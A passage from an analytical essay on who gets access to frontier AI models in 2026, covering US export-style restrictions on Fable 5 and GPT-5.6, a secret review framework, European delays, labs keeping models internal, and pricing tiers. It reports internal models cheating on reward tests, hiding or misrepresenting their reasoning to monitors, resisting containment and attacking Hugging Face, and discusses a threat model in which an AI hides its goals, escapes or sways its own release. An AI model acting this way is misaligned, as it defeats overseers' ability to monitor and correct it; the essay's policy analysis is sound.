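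The government could reply that some of the answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed for a cyberattack. Lawfare considers this arguable, but adds that it could justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters don't work. Other answers, such as a translated restaurant menu, are harmless. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also objects that the letter required a licence for the two models without specifying which answers would be controlled.

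The government lifted the order before anyone had settled these questions. A company that has to switch off its best product on a Friday evening can't wait for a court ruling, so an order can work for weeks even if its legal basis is doubtful.

### The return of Fable 5

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day.

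By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The company also made four undertakings:

- It would give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and let officials test the safeguards too.
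- It would quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work with the government and other labs on a voluntary security standard.

Anthropic described these as a mix of existing work and new proposals. None limits who may buy Fable 5 or requires the company to check customers' nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* found it unclear how Anthropic had answered the department's concern about foreign users.

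Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale of jailbreak severity. The scale would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the June weakness would score low on the first measure. An agreed scale could have given officials a reason to leave Fable 5 on sale while Anthropic repaired the filter.

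### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had shown officials GPT-5.6 before Anthropic lost Fable 5. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, then asked OpenAI to release the model to a small group of partners first. A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the US government had asked an American lab to restrict a model before launch.

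The preview began on June 26. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI gave the government the names of proposed customers, and officials responded with feedback. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, but refusing would have been risky because the government had just taken a competitor's best model off the market.

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it did not believe such gating "should become the long-term default", because the restriction kept the best tools from users, businesses, security workers and foreign partners. It had still agreed to the process because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

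During the preview, OpenAI restricted access to its flagship model, Sol, and also to Terra, which performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price, and Luna, which was cheaper still. A small business that only wanted to pay less for work GPT-5.5 could already do had to wait. The caution had some basis, because OpenAI's tests showed that all three models wrote better exploits when they had more time to reason.

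On July 9 OpenAI released the three models to the public after what it called a green light from the government. Sam Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He supported government testing as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick".

| Model | Government action | Who could use it during the restriction | What the public experienced |
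|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Binding order on June 12 | No customers | 19 days without it |
| Mythos 5 | The same order | No customers until June 26, then approved American organisations | No change, as it was never on general sale |
| GPT-5.6 | Request before launch | Partners whose names the government had seen | 13 days' wait after the preview began |

### What ended the restrictions

Officials credit new safeguards for the reversal of their decision, and the timing supports that explanation. Anthropic built a filter for the reported weakness, CAISI tested it, and Lutnick announced that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. But the filter can't fully explain the reversal. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same work, blocking the technique did little to make the world safer. The filter may have mattered mainly because it gave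 officials a concrete improvement to cite.

Talks between the company and the administration probably mattered too. After meeting technology executives around the G7 summit in mid-June, Trump said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat. He said this more than a week before the first approvals. Anthropic's commitments also gave the government earlier and wider access to future models, which it had wanted since the spring.

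Fear of losing to China divided Trump's allies. After the request to OpenAI, Sacks wrote that the president had been right to favour innovation in the race for AI, and that "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Security officials worried more about spies and criminals using the models. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, two evaluations had found that Chinese systems matched the best American ones in cybersecurity. AISI and CAISI later tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found it well behind, so the fear may have been exaggerated. Sacks's warning may have hastened Fable 5's return, but the government had already begun restoring Mythos 5 when he wrote it.

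Investors had financial reasons to object. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called government-controlled delays "hugely bearish" for the labs, meaning their valuations could fall. Other investors wanted the government involved, but with clear rules. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that it was hard to build a business around rules that kept changing.

There is little sign that users' anger changed the decision. Cancelling their subscriptions would not have hurt the Commerce Department but would have further hurt Anthropic, which wanted to serve them. Many of those who lost access to Fable 5 were also foreigners who can't vote in American elections.

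The talks were private, so outsiders cannot separate these causes with confidence. GPT-5.6 had no publicly known flaw to repair, yet the restriction on it also ended within weeks, once officials had tested the model and OpenAI had made changes. Most likely, testing and new safeguards made officials willing to approve both models, while commercial pressure and Chinese competition made a long delay unattractive.

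### A framework the public can't read

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary review process. On August 3 the White House said it had met the deadline but would not reveal the framework's contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials showed the framework to invited companies the next day but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies had to rely on memory, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) later reported.

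Most of what is known comes from people who attended those briefings. The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). During the 30-day review, it limits employees' access to the model and requires a detailed log of who uses it. If these limits apply to all of a lab's staff, the review would restrict internal use as well as public release.

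Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for sale. This makes the tests more informative, but more of the 30 days then delays the release. Large jumps in the best available model typically come three and a half months apart, so a full 30-day wait would take up more than a quarter of that time, although a lab could use some of the wait to finish its own safety work.

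Open-weight models are exempt. This protects the public's main alternative to closed models, but it also means a closed lab may have to wait while a developer of a similar open model does not. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials were considering an extension to open models. Such an extension would be hard to apply to Chinese developers or to copies already online.

Secrecy favours the companies that attended the briefings. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers were largely left out, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the document published. Semafor described an industry concern that companies that had not seen the rules would not volunteer for review. A start-up with a strong new model could break rules it has never read, or delay a release that the rules would allow.

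The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system. It has not stopped general releases. Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 all went on sale after the August briefings. But because the framework and the threshold are secret, outsiders can't easily tell how long the government held each model or what it asked the labs to change.

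The newest commitments concern safety monitoring more than access. On December 3 the companies that had signed September's White House Accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines make the accord easier to check. The commitments don't give anyone a right to use a model, though a bad audit could give the government grounds to ask for a delay.

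### A legal process or the labs' judgement

The main argument for letting a government review releases is that labs don't bear all the consequences of a mistake. If criminals use a new model to shut down hospitals, the lab keeps its sales revenue while patients suffer most of the harm. Intelligence agencies may also know of threats that a company can't see.

Such a review needs a basis in law so that companies know what to expect. Even on the day it lost Fable 5, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts". OpenAI publicly supported licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight under civilian leadership (Fortune, 2026), whereas the June order has the NSA decide which models to cover.

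Several critics think the government already licenses models informally. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab described the use of older powers as "a backdoor licensing regime". When there are no published criteria or right of appeal, officials can treat one company more harshly than another without explaining why. If Iwry is right, a good law would make an existing barrier more predictable and could lower it.

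Opponents of licensing answer that a formal process could be slow, expensive and open to abuse. A company as large as Google can employ a department to deal with regulators, but a new lab may not be able to. The entrepreneur Siméon Campos warned that labs could also learn to do well on the government's tests without becoming safer. Any fixed threshold becomes outdated once everyday models overtake restricted ones, as Opus 5.5 did on hacking tests.

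Leaving the decision to labs lets them respond faster. They know their models best, can change a filter within days, and lose customers if they are too cautious. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, argued that the labs had progressed rapidly because they were competing to overtake one another. But competition can tempt a lab to release a model before its safeguards are ready, and a lab that chooses its own trusted partners can favour its investors and best customers.

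The case for restricting a model depends largely on how much danger it adds to what people can already get. If several public models can do the same thing, as Anthropic found in June, a recall hurts users a great deal and protects few people. The case for review is stronger for a model like Astra, which is rated "Critical" for hacking. A law could require officials to compare each model with those already available, and let the lab go ahead after 30 days unless the government gives written reasons for a longer delay. Rules like these would have helped Fable 5's users more than a general promise that review is voluntary.

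### Earlier delays in Europe

Before 2026, Europeans were more likely to miss out on a model because of their own laws than because of American ones. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% (about 41) reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and 7% (about 26) reached the UK late or not at all. The study reports a total of 68 cases, so it appears to count a release twice if both markets were affected.

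Using public sources, the researchers tentatively identified regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases, or 82%. In nine others, the main cause seemed to be something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. Data protection law was the biggest regulatory obstacle, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Image, audio and video features seemed to face more trouble than text.

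These were mostly decisions by companies facing legal uncertainty, unlike the direct American order in June. The EU and UK had similar data protection laws, but the EU enforced them more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to language models. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest rate of the four companies. Delays became less common over time, perhaps because companies had learned what regulators would accept and had more to gain from selling everywhere.

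The UK never waited for the world's best model, as ranked by Epoch AI's index, and the EU waited once. Claude 3 Opus reached Anthropic's web app in the EU 71 days late, though European developers could use it through the API from the start. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model was late or missing in either market.

The figures are limited because companies don't always explain delays, and a company campaigning against a law has a reason to blame it. Euronews (2026) listed the EU's AI Act among the laws that companies most often cite, but GovAI found no strong evidence that it had delayed anything. The data also can't rule out that the act causes delays, because its rules for general-purpose models became enforceable only in August 2026, after the study ended. That month, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the Irish research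 group AIAL, noted that OpenAI had published the required summary of training data for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for Sol.

The study also measures Europe against the United States, so it doesn't count a model withheld from the public in both, such as Mythos Preview, as a European delay. It counts each release once, which gives a minor image tool the same weight as a flagship model used by millions. The study found that Europeans got the same public models as Americans in early 2026. But by then the public in both places was behind the organisations with trusted access.

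GovAI concluded that American national security concerns may now limit European access more than regulation does. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations in September, which is consistent with that conclusion.

### How other countries try to secure access

European governments had little influence over the June restrictions. Several leaders met Trump, Amodei and other lab executives at the G7 summit while Fable 5 was unavailable, but they did not discuss the order, according to RUSI, a British defence think tank. It is also unclear whether any foreign government can be a trusted partner under the American framework.

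One response is to build models at home. The European Commission has proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act to expand the infrastructure behind frontier AI, along with support for European open-source tools. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Such a model would be safe from an American order, but it would replace Fable or GPT only if it were nearly as good. That requires spending billions on training, and again every few months. CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, says Europe consumes open models that come overwhelmingly from American and Chinese labs and has very little influence over them.

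Governments can also bargain for access by offering labs something they need, such as sites and electricity for data centres. Britain can offer expertise as well. AISI tests leading models, sometimes before their public release, which gives British officials early knowledge of the dangers but does not give British companies the right to use the models.

Countries with less money have mostly adapted models for their own languages and needs. Latin American countries have developed Latam-GPT, and Africa, India and the Middle East have similar projects. Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, which it would still have if Beijing stopped exports of newer versions.

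## When a lab gains more from using a model than from selling it

Even if no government stops a lab from selling its best model, the lab may decide that it gains more from using the model than from selling it. A model that does the work of a skilled researcher can help the lab build its next model, but if the lab sells it, competing labs can use it to build theirs.

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, gave an early warning about this in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). The paper argued that researchers are a lab's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a lab whose model can do part of their job pulls ahead of its rivals. That lead then gives the lab a better model for the next round of research. Stix and colleagues expected labs to cut back outside access as this advantage grew, and thought some of the most advanced models might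 never leave the company. They admitted that outsiders knew very little about how labs used their own models.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen thought labs or governments would increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves. Twelve mentioned the danger of helping competitors, and ten mentioned limited computing power. One estimated that $100,000 of computing might do research work worth $1 million in salaries. The sample probably leans towards people who take such scenarios seriously, since some were chosen for having written about self-improving AI and only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part.

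### The sell-or-use rule

A chip can't answer a customer's question and run the lab's experiments at the same time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool". The cost of serving a customer therefore includes the value of what else the chip could have done, which economists call opportunity cost. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* argues that opportunity cost matters more to AI companies than electricity or other running costs, because the chips will be busy either way. Its example is Microsoft, whose finance chief said the company's cloud business would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all the AI chips that came online in two recent quarters. Microsoft used many of them for its own products and research instead.

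For each hour of computing, a lab gains by selling its best model if

P ≥ V + L

P is what customers pay for an hour of the model's work, and V is what that hour would be worth in the lab's own research or products. L is the value of the lead the lab loses by selling that hour.

A lab can lose its lead because competitors use its model in their research or train their own models on its answers. Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *AI Neutrality* (2026) describes how Anthropic also cut off a paying customer, the programming-tool company Windsurf, after reports that OpenAI might buy it. Anthropic's executives said they wanted to avoid helping OpenAI, but the lab had a second reason, since Windsurf competed with Anthropic's Claude Code.

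The following invented numbers show how the decision might change as the nearest rival gets closer, if an hour of the lab's own use is always worth $15.

| Nearest rival is behind by | Price (P) | Own use (V) | Lead lost (L) | V + L | Better use of the next hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $40 | $15 | $30 | $45 | The lab's own work |
| 6 months | $30 | $15 | $10 | $25 | Sale |
| 1 month | $14 | $15 | $1 | $16 | The lab's own work |

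A close rival leaves the lab with less of a lead to lose, which favours selling, but it also gives customers an alternative, which lowers the price. In the example, the lost lead shrinks faster than the price as the rival moves from 12 months behind to six. Once the rival is less than six months behind, the price falls faster. Real markets could follow a different pattern, so a close rival doesn't guarantee that a lab will sell its best model.

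The rule applies to the next hour of computing, and the answer changes as the lab moves chips from one use to the other. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so doubling the chips makes research only about 41% faster, and each extra hour is worth less than the one before. Gan's example starts with a lab that uses 50% of its computing to make models more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. If prices and the safety share stay fixed, this lab would stop selling its best model when its rival is 12 months behind. The customers' share would rise from 45% to 67% with a rival six months behind, and fall from 45% to 28% with a rival one month behind.

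Even that last cut is probably too large. If several labs moved chips from customers to research, customers would bid up the price of what was left. P should also include future sales, because a customer who leaves for a rival's better model may stay there. Both corrections strengthen the case for release when the race is close.

Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* instead predicts that a lab with a long lead will sell its model at a high markup, while a lab with a narrow lead will keep the model and build products that competitors can't match. The disagreement is mostly about L. If the lab in the table could halve its loss to $15 an hour, V + L would fall to $30 and it would sell even with a 12-month lead. Filters against distillation and limits on using the model for AI research, both of which Anthropic built into Fable 5, annoy some users but reduce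 the loss from selling to everyone else.

The rule also assumes that the lost lead grows steadily with sales, but competitors may learn most of what they need from a small number of answers. L would then be closer to a one-off loss from releasing the model at all, and a lab with a very large market would have more sales to offset it.

### What labs kept for themselves in 2026

Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview well before anyone else. According to the model's system card, Anthropic made an early version available for general internal use on February 24, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's systems. That was six weeks before the first Glasswing partners got access and 15 weeks before Fable 5 went on sale.

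Anthropic probably didn't gain much of a research lead from those weeks. It judged that the model could not compress two years of AI progress into one, the danger threshold in its safety policy. It also concluded that Mythos Preview's unusually large improvement had not come from AI speeding up research. The policy did not require Anthropic to withhold the model, so restricting it was a choice that commercial motives could also have influenced. One such motive was the shortage of chips. Another, as Stratechery pointed out, was that keeping the model from imitators would help Anthropic charge high prices.

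Model 2 is a better test because Anthropic used it heavily and had no plan to sell it. Anthropic's August risk report also mentioned Model 1, which was about as capable as Mythos 5. The company did not expect to deploy Model 1 widely, even among its own staff.

thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, picked out two measurements that give different impressions of how good Model 2 was. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general capability index, it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of normal progress. On CoBench, which asks a model to find the causes of problems that Anthropic's researchers have already solved, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. The test exaggerates the improvement over Mythos Preview, because Anthropic left out the problems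 that Mythos Preview could reliably solve.

These results fit a model that is especially useful for Anthropic's own work and only slightly better for everyone else. Such a model has a high V and an ordinary P, so the rule favours keeping it in-house even if no rival would learn anything from it. Anthropic's explanation to Axios was that Model 2 was an exploratory version. thezvi thought that danger or the fear of speeding up competitors could also explain the decision, and that Fable 5's slow sales gave Anthropic less reason to launch something stronger.

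Three months later, the concern was about much stronger models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, reported that many employees of the two labs no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Unreleased models had already shown their power in mathematics, where a version of Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and an OpenAI model had helped produce hundreds of proofs.

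Mills' sources said the strongest internal models were very hard to contain or control in tests. Labs train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models had become better at cheating to get the reward. Some also hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the labs to stop training new models. Staff also discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only. The report is good evidence of a serious argument inside the labs, but Mills does not say what share of employees held each view.

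OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic answered, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. It also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

### Experiments, safety and advantage

An unreleased model can mean several things, and each reason for withholding it should leave different traces.

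| Main reason for withholding | What the lab would be expected to do | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| The model is an experiment | Put whatever works into a later product | Model 2, by Anthropic's account |
| Outsiders could misuse it | Let staff use it, and sell it once safeguards work | Mythos Preview |
| The lab can't control it | Limit use by staff as well | The models in the November report |
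| It gives the lab an advantage | Use it heavily and refuse to sell it even when it is safe | None confirmed for a whole model |

Experiments matter least to the public, as long as their benefits soon reach a product. Model 2 was only about a month ahead on the general index, so a model released in the autumn could easily have caught up with it. But outsiders can't check whether one did, because Anthropic did not publish enough results to compare Model 2 with its later models.

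The difference between misuse and loss of control matters more. Keeping a model in-house works fairly well against criminals, since a few thousand employees are easier to check than millions of customers. It protects much less against a model that hides its reasoning and breaks out of its restrictions, because staff give internal models access to code, computers and training data. The November report was mainly about loss of control, so reserving those models for internal use would leave much of the danger in place while giving the labs the commercial advantage that Stix and colleagues described.

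No leading lab has admitted to withholding a safe, finished model purely for advantage, but a lab would have little reason to admit it, and safety is an easier reason to defend in public. The best evidence of this practice would be a model that staff use widely for months after it passes the lab's safety reviews, with no plan to sell it and no similar product on the way.

### Forecasts of a growing gap

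*Model access for third-parties* predicts that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months. It combines that delay with a forecast of how much AI will speed up software research, made by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. A speed-up of 2 means researchers with the model progress twice as fast as they would without AI.

| Forecast date | Speed-up from the lab's best model | From a model 3 months older | From a model 6 months older | Insiders' advantage |
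|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | About 2 | About 1.5 | 1.4 to 1.9 times |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 | 9 to 25 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 | 20 to 189 times |

The delay is the same in every row, but the advantage grows sharply because the forecast assumes that each model helps build the next one faster. If research still depended on slow experiments or scarce chips, the numbers would be much smaller. The essay warns that they are probably too high for outsiders, whose work often differs from software research. For example, a translator using a six-month-old model would not be 189 times worse off than one using the lab's newest model.

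Actual speed-ups were still small in 2026. Anthropic estimated in its August report that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its progress, though it was less sure of this than before. In September, Anthropic said Fable 5.1 remained well below its human researchers and engineers.

In June the essay's author also gave roughly a 10% chance that models of the Mythos class would be the last that almost anyone could buy, and thought it more likely than not that labs would keep superhuman AI researchers off the market until they had built something far more capable. The general release of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 in the autumn counts against the first possibility. The second concerns models that can replace researchers completely, which neither Astra nor Fable can do, so their release is little evidence for or against it.

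Field and colleagues' interviewees were less certain about that step than about the general trend. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected labs to keep models capable of AI research in-house and four expected a public release. The other six thought it would depend on the company, its culture or the government.

### Whether a lab could afford to stop selling

The most common objection is that labs need customers' money to build the next model. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that secret models are less likely than people think, because labs have to raise another $20 billion every year and investors want to see growing revenue. The sums have since grown. Big Technology concedes that withholding the best models would probably wipe out a lab's API revenue just as it prepares to sell shares. It also quotes Sam Altman, who rejects the idea because "Concentration of power with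 AI is a terrifying thing."

One reply is that investors could pay instead of customers. The discussion below *Model access for third-parties* suggests that a lab might show them an unreleased model in private. *how the ai labs make profit maybe eventually*, an essay from May 2026, is more doubtful, estimating that OpenAI or Anthropic could raise perhaps $250–500 billion more while making losses, but probably not $1 trillion. Anthropic's share sale in November raised less than a tenth of what it has committed to spend. Now that its shares trade publicly, it also can't freely show important secrets to favoured investors. Investors can fund a delay in sales of some months, but probably not a permanent end to them.

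A government could also pay, especially if it saw the models as a military asset, but it would have to pay a great deal. China's state AI fund of about $8 billion would replace roughly six weeks of Anthropic's revenue at the third quarter's rate. State money would make broad access less likely because the lab would depend less on sales, and a government paying that much would probably want to decide who could use the model.

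The May essay proposes that labs earn money by using their models in businesses of their own, such as trading on financial markets. Some knowledge is worth more when only one company has it. Suppose a trader finds a price difference between two exchanges that yields 1% on $100 million of trades a year, or $1 million. If a second trader learns of it, competition might shrink the difference to 0.5%. If they split the trades equally, each would then earn $250,000. A lab that sells a model able to find such opportunities lowers their value.

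But few industries work like this, and trading is too small to replace a large lab's sales. The essay puts the industry's net trading revenue at about $200 billion a year. Anthropic would need about a third of that to match its current revenue, but a former trader in the discussion thought a lab could build a trading business earning $1 billion or more within a year. Other readers pointed out that running a drug company takes skills that AI executives lack, and that shopping centres usually rent space to shops instead of selling clothes and coffee themselves. Open-weight models would also give competitors similar abilities within months.

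A lab would find it easier to keep its best model to itself and go on selling a smaller one. It could train the smaller model on the best model's answers, as one of Field and colleagues' interviewees expected. Customers would get a cheaper, fairly capable model, and the lab would avoid exposing its best one to imitators.

A lab could also sell finished work. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) discusses labs that perform tasks for customers directly or develop products with partners. A lab that helped a drug company, for example, could receive research funding, payments when a drug passed agreed stages, and a share of sales. According to Mills, some people at the labs favour a version of this for safety reasons, in which frontier models would be accessible only through products for business, science and mathematics.

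Sales of this kind could pay for a lab's research and still greatly reduce broad access. Patients might get a new drug and companies might get working software, but nobody outside the lab could try the model on a problem the lab had not thought of or did not want to solve. The need for revenue therefore protects public access to good AI products more reliably than public access to the best models.

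### The case against delaying only the public release

Many safety policies focus on a model's public release. *Beware delaying public deployment*, written by a member of the AI Futures Project in mid-2026, argues that this may be the wrong moment to focus on. It recommends that labs and governments not delay a public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

In this argument, a lab first uses an AI internally to help build a more capable successor, then releases the successor, which might be able to seize power if its goals were harmful. The disaster would happen after the release, but the earlier AI would already have shaped the successor's goals inside the lab. By the time anyone tested the successor for public use, it might be able to hide its intentions, escape, or influence the decision to release it. A long delay before public release would not address the risk from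 internal use. It would also leave outsiders knowing less about what the labs had built and without the best tools for safety research and defence, and it would give a small group more of the power.

The events of 2026 support part of this. Unreleased OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face in July, so a model can harm outsiders without going on sale. Withholding a model from customers can also speed up a lab's research if doing so frees chips. Under Gan's assumptions, a lab that shifted the 45% of its computing used to serve customers into research would progress about 38% faster. It would gain little if it kept using those chips to serve older models.

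The obvious objection to public release is that criminals also get access to the model. The essay concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. It describes the effect over the next one to five years as uncertain, because defenders learn from using new models and large jumps in public capability could catch them unprepared. Over a longer period, it argues that delay would probably do harm. It treats biology as a harder case than cybersecurity because biological weapons are harder to defend against, but notes that filters can block dangerous biology with less harm to defenders.

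The essay goes too far in suggesting that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it. It mainly considers global catastrophes, which it describes as very unlikely with a model of that class. Criminals could still have used the model to shut down hospitals or steal from companies, and in April most of the software flaws the model had found had no fix. The model had also sped up Anthropic's own work only modestly, so the research advantage that the essay warns about was small at the time. A delay of a few months to repair software and build filters was easier to justify for that model than the essay suggests.

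Faster AI research is "plausibly the biggest downside" of public release, according to the essay. Other labs can use a released model in their own research or distil it, which brings dangerous systems closer and leaves the leading lab less time to be careful. Labs can limit this by blocking requests about frontier AI research, as Anthropic does. But then only insiders can use the model for that research, which is their most important advantage and one the essay doesn't want them to have. Keeping the model from rivals could make everyone safer if the leader used its lead to slow down, but if it moved faster instead, outsiders would go without the model and be no safer.

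The essay acknowledges that delaying a release could also be a first step towards slowing internal use. In August, OpenAI paused some model work and delayed Astra at about the same time. Governments can also still learn of a danger from a restricted model, as they did with Mythos Preview, when officials began to consider mandatory reviews. The argument is therefore strongest against long, quiet delays during which a lab uses a model freely for AI research, and much weaker against a short, public delay with a clear condition for ending it.

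### Proposals to disclose or share internal models

The essay criticises California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act because they attach many of their duties to public release or sale, so a lab could postpone those duties by keeping a model in-house. But Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU, and found that "deploy" could cover a company's own use of a model in most of them.

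They recommend that labs test a highly advanced model for hidden goals before staff use it, decide which employees may use it, and set up two internal bodies to oversee this. Labs would also tell selected government agencies what the model can do and how they control it. Governments could offer electricity or better security in return. Almost all of Field and colleagues' interviewees favoured some kind of transparency but disagreed about fixed limits on AI research.

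Disclosure would make the gap visible, though it would not let anyone outside the lab use the model. Anthropic voluntarily made such a disclosure about Model 2 in its August report. But a report covers only one moment, and the August edition described the position on July 15, a month before the company published it.

*Model access for third-parties* proposes that labs give outside safety researchers the same models as their own staff, at cost. It lists dozens of possible recipients but suggests that three to five organisations might provide most of the benefit. Such access is currently uneven. OpenAI gave METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards so that METR could test it before release. Apollo Research had no version of Fable 5 without its limits on AI research, according to a comment on the essay. METR's access was for studying the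 model, whereas the proposal would let researchers use models for their own work. That would help with safety but would not give the general public any more access.

*Beware delaying public deployment* goes much further for models that can automate most AI research, proposing that labs release them to the public before using them for that research. This would completely remove the insiders' head start. It would also expose millions of people to a powerful model before the lab had much experience with it, and labs might respond by training such models in secret.

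A law could instead require each lab to let researchers at rival labs use any model it deploys internally. The leader would then lose its lead whether or not it sold the model to the public, so L would no longer affect its choice between selling the model and using it. Labs would also gain less from investing in AI that does AI research, because every competitor would benefit from it. But labs that were behind would catch up faster, which could speed up the race in the short term. The leader could also charge them a prohibitive price unless the law prevented it.

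Gan describes another approach, in which the AI Futures Project would reserve minimum shares of each lab's computing for customers and for safety research whose results others can see. The chips for the extra safety work would have to come from customers or from other research. Gan calculates that customers usually lose less when the chips come from them, because slowing research also delays better models. This reverses once a lab uses more than about 64% of its computing for research. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its computing costs are for uses other than serving paying customers, so slowing Anthropic's research would hurt customers less. A guaranteed share would keep chips available to customers, but a lab could use that share to run older models unless the rule also specified how close the public's model had to be to the lab's best.

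## Computing shortages, prices and usage limits

A lab can sell its best model to the public and still leave most people able to use it only a little. Extra copies of a word processor cost its maker almost nothing, but a frontier model occupies expensive chips every time it answers, and the lab also wants those chips for its own research. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026.

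Suppose a lab's chips can finish 100 jobs an hour and customers want 130. The lab could respond in three ways, all of which Anthropic uses. It could raise its price until customers drop 30 of the jobs, which shuts out people with small budgets first. It could cap each customer's use, which mainly affects heavy users. Or it could serve its best-paying customers first and make the others wait.

### What each plan includes

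Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written through the API. Opus 5.5 costs half as much, according to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*. Customers can run Fable up to 2.5 times as fast for double the price, Business Today reported. Goel noted that the November price cut made Fable 5.2 cheaper than GPT-6 Astra.

Subscribers instead pay a monthly fee for a usage allowance, and both labs reserve the fullest access to their strongest models for the expensive plans. The table draws on Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* and price list, OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* and *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, and software company Lindy's guide to the cheaper ChatGPT plans.

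| Plan | Access to the strongest models | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Free | No Fable or Opus | Limited use of the smaller Sonnet and Haiku |
| Claude Pro | Opus; Fable only for extra payment | Limits every five hours and every week |
| Claude Max | Fable for up to half the weekly allowance | Five times Pro's allowance; priority at busy times |
| Claude Ultra | Fable for up to half the weekly allowance | Ten times Pro's weekly allowance; priority at busy times |
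| ChatGPT Free | No Astra; chats use GPT-5.6 Luna | Unlimited text chats |
| ChatGPT Go, $8 a month | No Astra; reasoning uses GPT-5.6 Luna | Higher limits on images and files; may show advertising |
| ChatGPT Plus | Astra in the Work and Codex tools | Higher limits than Go |
| ChatGPT Pro, $100 to $500 a month | Astra in ordinary chats too | Fastest versions only at $500 |

Subscribers pay extra for Fable through usage credits, which they spend at API prices. The half-allowance that Pro subscribers got with Fable 5.2 in November was a temporary launch offer, and on the standard terms they pay for every Fable answer.

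Advertising can help fund access for people who pay little or nothing. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* announced tests of advertising in the Free and Go plans to help keep them available. So far, people on those plans have received Luna, which suggests that advertising can support cheap models more easily than Astra.

### How Fable 5 moved in and out of subscriptions

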